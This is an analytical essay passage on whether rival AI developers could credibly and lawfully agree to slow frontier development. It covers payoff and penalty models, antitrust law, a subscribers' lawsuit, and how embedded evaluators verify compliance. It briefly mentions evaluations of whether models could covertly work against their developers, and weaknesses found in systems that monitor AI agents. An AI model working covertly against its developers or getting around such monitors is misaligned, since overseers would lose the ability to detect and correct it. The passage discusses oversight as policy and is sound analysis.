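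Companies could also abuse a shared trigger for pausing. Alaga and Schuett worry that the leading company might dishonestly set off a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a company further behind might do so to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make this riskier, since several teams would probably have to take part in the deception. Honest pauses cause friction too, because companies whose models passed will want to resume work before the company whose model failed, and will see any delay as punishment for someone else's mistake.

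The proposal would need changes before it could restrain self-improvement. A test can show that one model is dangerous, but research can also speed up because a company is using several ordinary models well. Alaga and Schuett leave open which models count as "similar". A broad definition would let one bad result stop the whole industry, and a narrow one would let rivals carry on with models that differ in some minor way. They also warn that developers who keep improving their methods on small models during a pause could make a sudden leap when it ends. An agreement about self-improvement would therefore have to limit the research itself, including research by AI systems.

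### What makes the bargain worth keeping

Suppose two companies have agreed to pace their work. The table gives invented values for everything one of them cares about, including its profits and safety.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company paces** | 8 | 1 |
| **The company races** | 10 | 4 |

The rival faces the same choice. Without a penalty, racing is better whatever the other company does, since it yields 10 rather than 8 if the other paces and 4 rather than 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 4, although both would prefer the 8 from pacing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When developers say that reliable assurance would be enough for them to stop, they imply that racing while the other paces is worth less than 8 to them.

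Now let $p$ be the probability that the other side detects cheating, and let $F$ be the penalty for it. A company that races while its rival keeps the bargain can expect $10 - pF$. Keeping the bargain pays at least as well if

$$8 \ge 10 - pF, \quad\text{or}\quad pF \ge 2 .$$

If cheating has a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least 4. But the value of racing alone could rise above 10. A lead of a few months is useful while AI systems do little of the research, but rivals can close it. The same lead might decide the contest once the systems can build their successors. If the value of racing alone rises to 20, the condition becomes $pF \ge 12$.

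| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if racing alone is worth 10 | Penalty needed if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 12 |
| 50% | 4 | 24 |
| 20% | 10 | 60 |

The companies could each deposit a bond with someone neither of them controls, and forfeit it if they cheat. A bond is easier to collect than a fine because the money has already left the company. But a bond of 4, which is just enough today at a 50% chance of detection, would be far too small if the prize doubled. The expected gain from cheating would then be $20 - 2 = 18$, compared with 8 for keeping the agreement. The companies would have to raise the bond as the prize grew, and the company most tempted to cheat would have the most reason to refuse the increase.

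A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose it could lose at most 10. If racing alone is worth 10, a penalty of 10 deters it as long as the chance of detection is at least 20%. If racing alone is worth 20, the penalty would have to be 12 even if detection were certain, which is more than the company could lose.

In practice, the penalties needed to deter cheating would be awkwardly large. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed its shares. If racing alone could add a tenth to that, and cheating had a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to be at least $400 billion. That is about six years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, and a company that owes billions and needs cash for computing power could not deposit anything close to it.

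Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, so that they grow with the company. This helps, but it has a limit. Let $T$ be the value of racing alone, and suppose that a cheat who is caught forfeits a share $s$ of it. Keeping the bargain pays if

$$8 \ge T(1 - ps), \quad\text{or}\quad ps \ge 1 - \frac{8}{T} .$$

The share can't exceed 1. Even if the cheat lost everything, the chance of detection would have to be at least 20% when $T$ is 10, 60% when it is 20, and 90% when it is 80. Larger penalties can make up for poor detection while the prize is small, but the agreement depends more on inspection as the prize grows.

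Courts may not enforce very large penalties. American courts usually uphold a payment for breach fixed in a contract if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. In the example, the company that kept its word gets 1 instead of 8, so its loss is 7. If racing alone is worth 10, a payment of 7 deters cheating when the chance of detection is at least two in seven, but if racing alone is worth 20, it doesn't deter cheating even when detection is certain. The public might lose much more than either company, but its loss normally doesn't count towards what one company owes the other. Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer could decide to break the agreement and pay.

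Inspectors can also deter cheating by catching it early enough for the rival to catch up, which leaves the cheat with only the 4 that comes from both racing. With no penalty, cheating then brings an expected $10(1-p) + 4p$, which is no better than 8 once $p$ reaches one third. With a prize of 20, the chance of detection would have to be three quarters. Cloud companies could also make cheating less rewarding by cutting off computing power to a company that broke the agreement, an idea Alaga and Schuett mention. This would work poorly against a developer with its own data centres.

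### When each side may leave if the other cheats

Few companies would sign an agreement that bound them while a rival raced ahead. They will want to be released from the agreement, including its penalty, if the other side breaks it. With such a release, mutual racing remains stable however large the penalty is. A company that believes its rival is racing gets a payoff of 1 if it stays in the agreement and 4 if it leaves, so it will leave, and the rival will reason the same way.

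A penalty can therefore make pacing stable without ensuring that companies pace. Each has to trust the other enough. If $q$ is the probability a company gives to its rival keeping the bargain, pacing brings it an expected $8q + 1(1-q)$ and racing brings $(10 - pF)q + 4(1-q)$. Pacing is at least as good when

$$q \ge \frac{3}{1 + pF} .$$

With an expected penalty of exactly 2, a company would have to be certain that its rival would keep the agreement. Doubling the expected penalty to 4 lowers the required confidence to 60%, so a sensible designer would set the penalty well above the minimum. A false rumour that a rival has started a secret training run could lower confidence enough to end an agreement that both companies were keeping.

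The designer could also pay the forfeited bond to the company that kept its word. If the expected payment were at least 3, a company facing a cheat would get at least $1 + 3 = 4$ by staying in the agreement, which is no less than the 4 it would get by racing. Only one company would then be racing instead of two. But each company could make money by accusing the other, so somebody independent would have to judge the accusations. Money might also be poor compensation for a company whose rival had lost control of a self-improving system.

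### Clauses that both sides want to drop

An agreement between rival developers can fail because one of them breaks it, but it can also end with everyone's consent. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what the parties must do in every situation that might arise. Practically all contracts are incomplete, and one about future AI certainly would be. Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), studied what happens when parties can revise such a contract after they learn which situation they are in. The parties will generally revise it if both can gain.

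OpenAI and Microsoft are partners who also compete, and for years they had a binding contract under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", but the definition of AGI in its Charter was too vague to settle a dispute worth billions. Willison recounts how the companies later adopted a financial test, which became public in December 2024. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profit they were due, about $100 billion in total. Profit was easier to measure, but it was a poor guide to safety, since a company might keep its most dangerous system off the market or earn huge profits from a harmless one.

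In October 2025 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and now cover models built after AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft would have to keep within limits on computing power, set well above the training systems of the time. Few known contracts between AI developers have come so close to a brake on AI development, though this one applied only to Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology, and at a level that nobody had reached.

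On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. Two months later, on 27 April, they announced a new deal under which OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement doesn't mention the limits on computing power, so outsiders can't tell whether they still apply.

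The clause was legally binding while it lasted, but it divided rights and money and never required OpenAI to stop building anything. OpenAI had presented it partly as a way to keep AGI under the control of its nonprofit for the benefit of humanity, but the public was not a party to the contract. An independent panel did not protect the public either, because the two companies that had referred the question to the panel could agree to withdraw it.

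An agreement to slow down could end in the same way. Suppose both companies are pacing, which is worth 8 to each, when a new market makes racing together worth 9 to each but the added danger leaves everyone else 20 worse off. The companies sign an amendment that deletes the limit. Neither has cheated, so neither pays a penalty, whatever the size of the bond. They might not need an amendment. If the contract limited training runs and a new method produced the same gains without a large run, they could agree that the limit did not apply.

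An agreement meant to protect outsiders therefore needs an outsider who can enforce it. In many countries the parties to a contract can give a third person the right to sue under it, and they could state that this right cannot be removed without that person's consent. They could agree to forfeit the bond to an outsider if they cancelled the agreement early, as well as if they broke it. Or they could put their promises into a court order, which only the court could change. Alaga and Schuett ultimately prefer a regulator because they think democratic institutions should be involved when public safety is at stake, and a private agreement gives the public little assurance.

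The outsider must also want to enforce the agreement. A national government has the most power, but it may care more about winning the AI race. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A government with that view could waive its rights as readily as the companies could delete the clause. It would be safer to give several bodies with different interests, such as a state attorney general and an independent safety organisation, separate rights to enforce the agreement. The companies would then need the consent of all of them to drop the limit.

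## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Outside enforcers could make a slowdown agreement harder to cancel, but the agreement itself might be illegal. Competition law treats rivals who agree to produce less as a likely cartel, and good motives are a poor defence. Lawyers might therefore advise a company not to sign, even if it wanted to.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute since 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Breaking it can be a crime, and people who lose money because of a violation can sue for three times their loss.

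Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A company may slow down on its own, even in response to rivals slowing down, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that such parallel behaviour is not enough for a lawsuit. But companies can form an agreement without signing anything or even talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas, and they largely complied. The Court found a conspiracy because each distributor had gone along knowing that the others were being asked too.

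Judges assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too, because buyers pay more when competing firms all sell less.

A coordinated pause looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that rivals would be agreeing when they will and will not bring products to market. A judge might still weigh the pause's effects before condemning it. The Supreme Court did this for a limit on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because a sports league can't exist unless its teams cooperate. The NCAA lost anyway, and AI developers would have a weaker claim to the same weighing of effects, since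 each can build and sell models without the others.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association that forbade its members to bid against one another on price argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. Developers might also argue that common standards give customers a better product, because customers want safe models but can't judge safety themselves, though this argument supports a shared safety test better than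 a shared halt.

The US government has treated an agreement to slow innovation as a restraint of trade before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the country's big carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case by promising not to do so. An AI slowdown is meant to make the public safer, whereas the carmakers' alleged agreement made it less safe, but both involve rivals deciding together how fast a technology should improve.

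### From a lone pause to a binding one

Stronger commitments carry greater legal risk. Felstead assesses several forms of pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, and the same reasoning applies to the looser promises that the companies have made.

| Step | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | No | Very low |
| Companies publicly praise one another's plans to slow down | Open to dispute | Low, unless they then slow down together |
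| Each promises to slow down if named rivals do | Probably, once they act on the promises | High |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor | Possibly, through the auditor | Considerable, but easier to defend |
| Rivals sign a joint contract with penalties | Yes | Highest, since a court could condemn it outright |
| A law orders each company to stop | No | Little or none |

A conditional commitment carries legal risk. In 2000, a federal appeals court decided a case in which the retailer Toys "R" Us had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker was willing only if its competitors did the same, and the court treated that condition as evidence that the makers had agreed with one another. A developer that promises to slow down only if its competitors do is setting the same kind of condition. An auditor with separate contracts with every developer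 could also be in the retailer's position, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. Stopping would be OpenAI's own decision, but the rival would have to accept the help. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) therefore concludes that carrying out the promise might create an unlawful agreement to limit output.

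Firm commitments, notice to rivals, inspection and penalties make a pause believable, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence that rivals had agreed to restrict output. A vague understanding is safer in court but less likely to slow developers down.

Fear of a lawsuit can discourage even lawful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working together would attract regulators' attention. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public, and Felstead suggests this worry may have been why.

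### The European rule

A pact signed in California would also have to satisfy European law if it affected customers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

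Article 101 allows an exemption under four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that safer AI is progress and that its users benefit. They would find it harder to show that a joint halt was indispensable if each could have improved its safeguards alone, or that enough competition remained if every leading company had joined. They would also have to judge for themselves whether the agreement qualified, and could be fined up to 10% of worldwide revenue if they were wrong.

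### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that slower improvement would make their subscriptions less valuable.

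The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* built their complaint almost entirely from public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptance. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, acknowledged that the three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had by then spent several weeks working together. The plaintiffs also rely on a July statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware).

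The plaintiffs object to competitors managing the danger among themselves, though they do not claim that the companies invented it. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements governed its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption.

But Stan reports that they do cite Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason to keep their legal doubts private, which would make a slowdown harder for the public to monitor.

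The plaintiffs have yet to show that the companies agreed to slow down. The only specific promise in the September replies was Altman's to admit evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence because it points to private talks, but those talks could have been about security tests. If the court lets the plaintiffs demand internal documents, they may find out what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something.

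By late October, SpaceXAI wanted to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration, as Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused to let the company separate from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had an unlawful agreement.

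In another suit, with the opposite aim, nonprofit groups asked a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. If the groups won, the companies would stop under a court order, which is much safer under the Sherman Act than stopping by agreement.

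### What officials will accept

Officials have been sceptical of an exemption but open to safety cooperation. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their statements from September. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. He said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.

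Two of their predecessors from the Biden administration broadly agreed. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws covered dangerous products and had no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law didn't forbid genuine work on safety and security. All four positions apply more easily to sharing a warning about a hacking technique than to jointly delaying training.

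Companies could take up Woodward's offer by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe a specific plan, and the department would say whether it intended to challenge the plan. This can be fast. In 2020 the department took about a week to clear a plan by medical-supply distributors to cooperate during the pandemic. But the distributors wanted to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas AI developers would be asking to produce less. Even with a letter, subscribers or state attorneys general could still sue.

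The agencies could instead publish general guidance. Woodward cites their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they assured companies that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law. A similar statement could cover incident reports and newly found weaknesses in models. It would not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development, because the 2014 statement dealt with threat information, not competitors' output or strategic plans. The agencies withdrew their wider guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against that withdrawal, so he may be more willing to write new guidelines than to support an exemption. Felstead would like new guidelines to explain when a court should weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it outright.

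For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of competition experts about slowing AI for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One doubted that officials were competent to weigh lost competition against safety. That is a good reason for Congress to make that judgment, though several of the experts trusted Congress even less.

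Congress could create a safe harbour, which would protect companies from antitrust liability if they met certain conditions. In 2015, the year after the agencies' statement, it created one for sharing information about cyber threats. Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

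The limit on damages could matter a great deal. Suppose a court found that a six-month slowdown had cost each of 50 million subscribers $5 a month. Their total loss would be $1.5 billion, which the ordinary rule would triple to $4.5 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies, which would have no right to make the others pay a share.

Informal encouragement from officials would not protect developers who agreed to slow down. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord would not protect developers either, even though the president signed it.

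### Replacing the agreement with a law

If a statute required every developer to stop at the same threshold, none would need an agreement with its rivals. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies may lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long held that joint petitions to the government do not violate the Sherman Act.

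Amodei offered what he called an early outline of such legislation on 30 November. Its five principles, as ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them, are these:

1. **Risk assessment.** Besides assessing each frontier model at the start of training and of internal use, developers would publicly report serious incidents.
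2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for loss of control and for threats to cybersecurity and national security. They would also attack the company's defences to see how well it protects its models from theft. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to let evaluators check that its safeguards work as it claims.
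4. **Speed limits.** A longer version of the waiting period that Anthropic is trying out would become compulsory.
5. **Pacing.** The law would either cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research or block models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards.

Amodei prefers the second form of pacing because it gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards, whereas a cap on computing power only slows them down. InfoCom adds that a company would remain liable for the harm it caused even if it had followed the rules. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China to accompany the programme, so that American developers can be careful.

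The outline is not a bill, but Amodei has also urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump has dismissed such calls. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

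### The case that this is a cartel

A joint pause could be good business even if there were no danger, so critics can be suspicious of one without assuming that the companies are lying about the danger. Firms that fix prices face the same kind of payoffs as the two companies in the earlier pacing example. A company that stopped alone could lose customers to newer products, but if all the leading companies stopped, customers would have no better product to switch to, and every company would save the cost of its next training run. An outsider could not easily distinguish a sincere pact from a cynical one, especially when the companies hold most of the evidence about the danger.

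The leaders could also use safety rules to shut out newcomers. If audits, evaluators and safety cases cost $100 million a year, they would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but could take a young company's entire budget. Chinese critics see a similar motive in the international part of Amodei's plan. China Daily, a state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, described the proposed arrangement as a "club" that had drafted its membership rules before announcing its guest list.

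Established firms have used safety in this way before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited more than 200 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and won by four votes. Plastic conduit may have carried real fire risks, but the steel makers had an interest in exaggerating them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could not escape antitrust liability by presenting their campaign as an attempt to influence the law.

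Defenders of regulation reply that safety rules and competition often coexist. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This shows that regulation need not ruin an industry, but an industry can thrive while its largest firms keep newcomers out.

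A better reply is that the effect on competition depends on whom the rule restrains. A waiting period for the strongest models slows the leaders and leaves smaller companies free to catch up, while a costly licence for every developer holds smaller companies back and protects the leaders. The rule should therefore depend on what a model can do, with simpler requirements for companies well below the frontier. The objection still holds in part, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the same limit and could not overtake companies that already had the customers.

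Ferguson's complaint also applies more to some proposals than to others. He was worried about regulation combined with an exemption, but companies don't need an exemption to obey a public speed limit separately. They would need one only to set the limit among themselves, and the cartel objection is most convincing in that case. The leading companies could still lobby for a law that suited them, so Congress would also have to take evidence from smaller developers, customers and independent researchers.

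### Conditions for an exception

If Congress moves too slowly and rivals have to cooperate first, a narrow exception could limit the harm from their cooperation. It could let them halt a specified kind of training after a specified test result, while forbidding any agreement about prices, customers or products already on sale. Publishing the terms would let competitors and customers object, though the parties would have to keep some test details secret to avoid helping attackers. Any developer should be able to join on the same terms, and someone other than the leading companies should set the threshold.

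American law already contains a procedure with several of these protections. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, companies can make government-sponsored "voluntary agreements" and gain a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Congress designed the procedure mainly to increase supplies for national defence, so it would not suit a slowdown well. The president would also have to find a threat to national defence before the procedure could begin.

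Expiry dates prevent an emergency measure from becoming a permanent cartel, but they also weaken the commitment, because a company may start preparing to race if the pact is due to end in three months. Renewal could require a public finding that the danger remains, made well before the deadline so that companies know whether the pact will continue.

The Mondaq analysis advises companies to keep making their own decisions and to exchange as little commercially sensitive information as possible. Companies can easily follow this advice when they share threat warnings, but they cannot fully follow it in a binding pause, because each gives up part of its freedom to decide. They can still limit the information they exchange. Each company needs to know whether its rivals have stopped, but detailed reports about training plans would also help the companies run a cartel. An independent inspector could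 receive those reports and tell the other companies only whether each rival had complied.

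## Checking that everyone keeps the agreement

An inspector who tells rivals only whether a company has complied must be able to detect breaches. Some would be harder to detect than those that leave evidence throughout a data centre, because their only trace would be a few lines in a log that the company itself keeps.

### What a breach would leave behind

A company that secretly trained a frontier model during a pause would need to use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The training run would leave traces in electricity use, chip purchases and the schedule that assigns chips to jobs, and many employees would have to know about it. The company could hardly hide the data centre, but it could disguise the run as ordinary business, because the same chips also run finished models for customers.

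Suppose the agreement includes a waiting period like Anthropic's, and on the fifth day a researcher asks the new model to design an experiment for its successor. That takes very little computing power. The evidence would be access logs, the request and any code the model wrote, all on the company's machines. Nobody outside the company would notice, and the company could delete the records or never make them.

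A company that relabels a capabilities project as safety research might not have to hide anything. Inspectors could see which people, chips and models the team used and still have to judge what the work was for. The team's original request for computing time and the results it chose to measure would help them decide. They could also track the method afterwards, and would have good reason to question the company if it soon appeared in the training of the next model.

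Monitoring chips from outside the company could catch a secret training run, but only someone inside could catch a barred request or a false label.

### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions about the risk.

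Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when the question is important enough. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

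OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms, which are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
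| Faculty (part of Accenture), at Anthropic | Model abilities, resistance to attack and intended behaviour | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
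| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's evaluators can get model checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. But they have no access to the company's Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. A company could use those powers to keep evaluators from discovering a project it had relabelled.

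Amodei's September plan gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. As thezvi observes, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers that, which is the larger gap for a pact. METR's team at Anthropic might notice a broken waiting period, but under OpenAI's terms nobody has the job of checking for one at OpenAI.

### What evaluators may publish

METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In early October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions, and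 OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted. Newer evaluators, such as SecureBio, start at a lower tier where they need permission to publish.

METR's November assessment tested these terms. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redactions are less of a problem for a pact than for the public, because rivals mostly need a verdict. But if the verdict depends on interpretation and a very large penalty depends on it, both the accused company and its accusers will demand to see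 the reasoning.

A more serious obstacle is that Apollo's terms at OpenAI bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. But an employee's remark may be the first and only sign of a barred use or a false label. A pact should let evaluators pass such remarks to an agreed investigator immediately, even if they can't publish them.

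### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to meter use of their models. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could keep working if it lost a company's goodwill. Accenture meets the standard less clearly, because it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting, although Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

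Friendship, like money, can compromise an evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR could not meet the standard expected of an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

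METR's record partly addresses this concern. It published a speed-up figure for Anthropic that was higher than the company's own earlier estimates, and in separate three-week exercises its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Most people who understand frontier training also come from the same small community, so excluding everyone with friends in it might leave only evaluators who could not recognise a breach. Social ties probably matter most when evaluators have to judge whether a project was really about safety, and least when they are checking whether a log entry exists.

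The small size of review teams is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack ran into this problem. They had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

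None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

A contract between rivals could correct much of this. It could make expelling an evaluator a breach and require a temporary stop whenever an evaluator reports a probable violation. Each company could also choose some of the evaluators who work at the other, since competitors have a strong incentive to pick strict ones. The contract should also specify the evaluators' access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, and that the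 EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

The companies reasonably fear leaks, but guarding against them makes it harder to compare one company with another. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR already separates its Anthropic team from its other researchers, and METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds. Under such restrictions, no individual could check both companies' compliance with an agreement, so the separate teams would need common definitions of a breach and someone they could all report to.

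### Records and the people who keep them

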